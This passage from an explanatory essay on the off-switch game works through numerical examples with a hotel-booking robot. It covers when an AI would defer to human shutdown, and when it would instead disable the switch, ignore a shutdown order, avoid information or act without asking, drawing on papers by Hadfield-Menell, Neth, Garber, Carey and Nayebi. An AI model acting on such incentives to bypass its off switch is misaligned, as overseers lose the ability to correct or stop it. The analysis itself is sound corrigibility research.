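For the last hotel, deferring is worth 18, as before. With two left, deferring is worth 0.6 × (30 + 18) = 28.8, and booking the first without asking is worth 10 + 18 = 28, so Robbie asks. With three left, deferring is worth 0.6 × (30 + 28.8) = 35.28, but booking the first without asking is worth 10 + 28.8 = 38.8, so Robbie books the first without asking and leaves the switch working for the other two.

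The proof fails here because shutdown no longer has the same value as skipping one action. If Harriet counted the later bookings among the losses from pressing the switch, she would put up with a slightly bad hotel to keep Robbie on, and the theorem would apply again with U redefined. But the switch would still be a poor way to reject a single hotel, because pressing it also gives up the later bookings.

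*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives an example in which the robot can also ignore the human's answer. In each of 100 rounds, it can take action a, worth −1, or action b, worth 1. It proposes a, and the human tells it to shut off. With 99 rounds left, the robot does better by staying on and proposing b. The post proposes adding a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without shutting the robot down. The human can then save the shut-off command for when the robot has nothing useful left to do, so the robot has no reason to disobey it. In the hotel example, "wait" would make asking worth 18 in every round, and Robbie would always ask.

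### Finding out some other way

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information about U might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. With a rational human, this plan can at best match free deference, which already yields max(U, 0), the most any plan can yield. The plan would be worth 18, the same as asking, if Robbie learned U exactly, but it could be worth less if Robbie learned less. For example, if Harriet's old travel diary revealed only whether U is above 20, reading it and then deciding would be worth 16.

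The plan can win if asking is more expensive. Let V be what Robbie expects from consulting the other source and deciding for itself, and k the cost of doing so. This beats asking straight away if

V − k > G − c.

If the source reveals U exactly, V equals G and Robbie chooses the less costly way to learn U. If the source is the diary and reading it is free, reading is better than asking straight away when a question costs more than 2.

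However, Robbie could read the diary without disabling the switch, and then ask only if still in doubt. If the diary shows that U is above 20, Robbie doesn't need to ask. If it shows that U is below 20, the remaining range is −40 to 20 and asking Harriet is worth 3.33, so Robbie should still ask if the price is lower than that. The diary therefore lowers the highest price at which Robbie should ask from 8 to 3.33, and makes asking unnecessary 40 per cent of the time.

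Robbie also doesn't have to stop a rational Harriet from pressing the switch while it reads. She would press it only if the hotel were bad, and then Robbie wouldn't want to book it either. But if Harriet made mistakes, Robbie would have a reason to disable the switch. If she answered wrongly 5 per cent of the time, deferring would be worth 16.7, while disabling the switch and learning U exactly would still be worth 18.

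The limit of max(U, 0) also assumes that Robbie researches only this hotel. If Robbie might find a better one, "search, then book the best" is a different action with its own value to Harriet. A rational Harriet who knows that value can judge this plan too, so Robbie again loses nothing by proposing it before starting the search.

### Robots that avoid information

Neth argues that some robots might not defer because they don't want to learn what people prefer. He considers three kinds of agent to which Good's theorem about free information does not apply: those that are especially averse to risk, those that don't assign precise probabilities, and those that doubt they will update their beliefs correctly.

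The first kind might follow risk-weighted expected utility, a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. The agent starts from the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the weight is the probability p itself, the result is ordinary expected utility. A risk-averse agent uses a smaller weight. With p², for example, it values an even chance of 0 or 100 at ¼ × 100 = 25 instead of 50. The table applies this rule to the two hotels, with a rational human who decides at the switch.

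| Hotel and decision rule | Book | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60, expected utility | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| −40 to 60, risk-averse | −6.7 | 0 | 7.2 |
| −10 to 90, expected utility | 40 | 0 | 40.5 |
| −10 to 90, risk-averse | 23.3 | 0 | 24.3 |

The risk-averse robot defers in both cases. For the second hotel, its incentive to defer is almost 1, about twice that of a robot that maximises expected utility. Deferring to a rational human is at least as good as either alternative for every value of U, and the theory never ranks such a move lower.

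Neth explains that such agents avoid information because they give special weight to the risk that evidence will mislead them. Suppose a hotel is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to Harriet, and a travel guide recommends 18 per cent of the hotels she would like and 2 per cent of those she wouldn't. If the guide recommends this hotel, a risk-averse Robbie will be 90 per cent sure that she would like it, and will book it. Before opening the guide, Robbie therefore faces a 9 per cent chance of gaining 10, a 1 per cent chance of losing 10 and a 90 per cent chance of 0. It values this prospect at

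−10 + 0.99² × 10 + 0.09² × 10 ≈ −0.12,

so it prefers to leave the guide closed and switch itself off. A robot that maximises expected utility would expect 0.8 from reading the guide. The same would happen if Harriet approved good and bad hotels at the guide's rates: the risk-averse robot would refuse to defer to her, and the other would defer. If she were rational, the risk-averse robot would value deferring at 2.5. For this kind of agent, then, Neth's argument needs imperfect signals.

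An agent without precise probabilities keeps a set of candidate beliefs. One cautious rule is to judge each move by its lowest expected utility under any of them. Deferring to a rational human is at least as good as the other moves under every candidate, so it also ranks at least as high under this rule. Yet a robot using the rule might refuse to hear the human's answer. Suppose Robbie is 60 per cent sure that a hotel is worth 10 to Harriet, and otherwise it is worth −10, so booking has an expected value of 2. Harriet will nod or shake her head, but Robbie doesn't know whether a nod means yes or no where she comes from, and can't put a probability on either.

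If Robbie watches Harriet's gesture before deciding, one of its candidate beliefs will imply that the hotel is certainly bad, whichever gesture she makes. Robbie will then switch itself off and get 0, so it would rather book without watching, which is worth 2. But if Harriet operates the switch herself, she stops the booking exactly when the hotel is bad. Deferring to her is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so Robbie prefers it to both alternatives.

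This robot may also refuse to defer if Harriet makes mistakes at the switch. Suppose Robbie knows only that her error rate is between 0 and 50 per cent. In the worst case, deferring is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so Robbie books without asking. A robot that assumed an error rate of 25 per cent would expect 3.5 from deferring, so it would ask.

Neth's third agent doubts that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth notes that exact updating by Bayes' rule is computationally intractable in general, and that a sufficiently advanced AI would probably realise its own updating could go wrong. Suppose Robbie will hear Harriet's answer correctly but has a 2 per cent chance of drawing the wrong conclusion and doing the opposite. For the hotel worth between −10 and 90, hearing her answer and then deciding is worth 39.68, slightly less than booking at once. But if her answer takes effect automatically,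 deferring is worth 40.5. Robbie's doubts about its own reasoning are therefore a reason to let her operate the switch. They would be a reason not to defer only if Robbie also doubted that it would carry out her decision, and the rules of the game exclude that possibility.

In a footnote, Neth makes a related distinction between a robot that automatically implements the human's answer, which may have a reason not to defer if her signals are misleading, and one that decides again after hearing her, which may not defer because it expects the information to do harm. He says the distinction makes no difference in the original game, so his argument about avoiding information does not refute Theorem 1. The argument matters for robots that must work out what to do with a verbal answer, and for robots that face fallible people. A switch that physically cuts the power is closer to the rule in the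 game.

### A human who does not know everything

If the human has facts that the robot lacks, as in the footnote by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that is a reason to keep the switch. But the robot may also know something she doesn't. A rational human may then stop a good action because her best choice depends on the information she has. The proof fails in that case because it assumes she approves exactly when U is at least 0.

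Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study this situation with an assistant that has code for deleting files. The human's operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

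| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human doesn't learn which code the assistant has. Running the code is worth −1 to her on average with version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 with version 2.0, so she approves. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human still refuses with version 1.0 and approves with version 2.0. She now blocks only the crash worth −5, so the four payoffs are 3, −1, 5 and 0, which average 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that this is the best pair of strategies. By not asking about legacy code, the assistant gives up the chance to avoid a harmless failure worth −1 but keeps a success worth 3 that she would have blocked.

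Telling her which code it has would be better still, because she could then approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer without reducing the payoff. The same is true if the human already knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, as in the original game. If instead the assistant knows everything relevant that the human knows, it never needs to ask.

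It would be natural to expect an assistant to ask more often as the human becomes better informed. Garber and colleagues show that it may ask less. In a second version of the game, her system is equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

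If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by always asking. She approves only if the version is 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the full number, the assistant does best by running type A without asking and asking only about type B, for an average payoff of 4/3. Asking about type B is more useful than before because she can refuse it on version 1.0 and approve it on 1.1. If the assistant still asked about both types, she wouldn't know which one she was judging, and the average would be 7/6.

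In these examples, the assistant avoids the switch because doing so gives the human a higher payoff. Garber and colleagues warn that this may still be worrying if the payoff function leaves out some of what the human cares about. They also ask whether such examples are common in practice, which their proofs do not establish.

### A wrong model, and deference without uncertainty

Carey's robot avoids the switch because its model of the human is wrong. A plan is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to her, and only she knows which. In 10 per cent of cases, a sign error makes the robot think the two values are 2 and 54. It then expects the plan to be good whatever she wants, so an order to shut down gives it no reason to stop. The 5 per cent of cases that end at −50 lower the average by 2.5, more than the other cases add. If the robot is hard-coded to obey shutdown orders, she can average 0.9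 by ordering a safe action worth 1 and then shutdown, which only a faulty robot will need to carry out. But if a faulty robot can reach its goal by a route where she can't order a shutdown, it will take that route.

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference part of what the robot values. The robot no longer simply shares the human's payoff. It adds up five separate terms, with weights α₁ to α₅ in decreasing order:

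1. deference, which is 1 if the robot waits for the human and −1 if it acts or switches itself off;
2. keeping the off switch usable;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding side effects and irreversible changes;
5. doing the task, with a utility between −B and B.

The weights ensure that the lower terms can't outweigh deference. Waiting instead of acting gains 2α₁ from the first term. At most, it could lose 2α₃ on truthfulness, α₄ on side effects and 2Bα₅ on the task. Nayebi therefore requires

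α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅.

The robot then waits even if it is certain of U, expects the human to err, or knows things she doesn't. Nayebi points out that this avoids the effect Garber and colleagues found, in which changing what each side knows can make the assistant defer less.

This kind of deference doesn't guarantee that the human benefits. Nayebi proves that the human's average payoff is at least 0 if shutdown is not harmful on average and she presses the switch whenever going ahead looks worse than shutdown, given what she knows. The robot's reason to wait doesn't depend on how well she decides, so a driverless car built this way would also wait for a toddler's permission.
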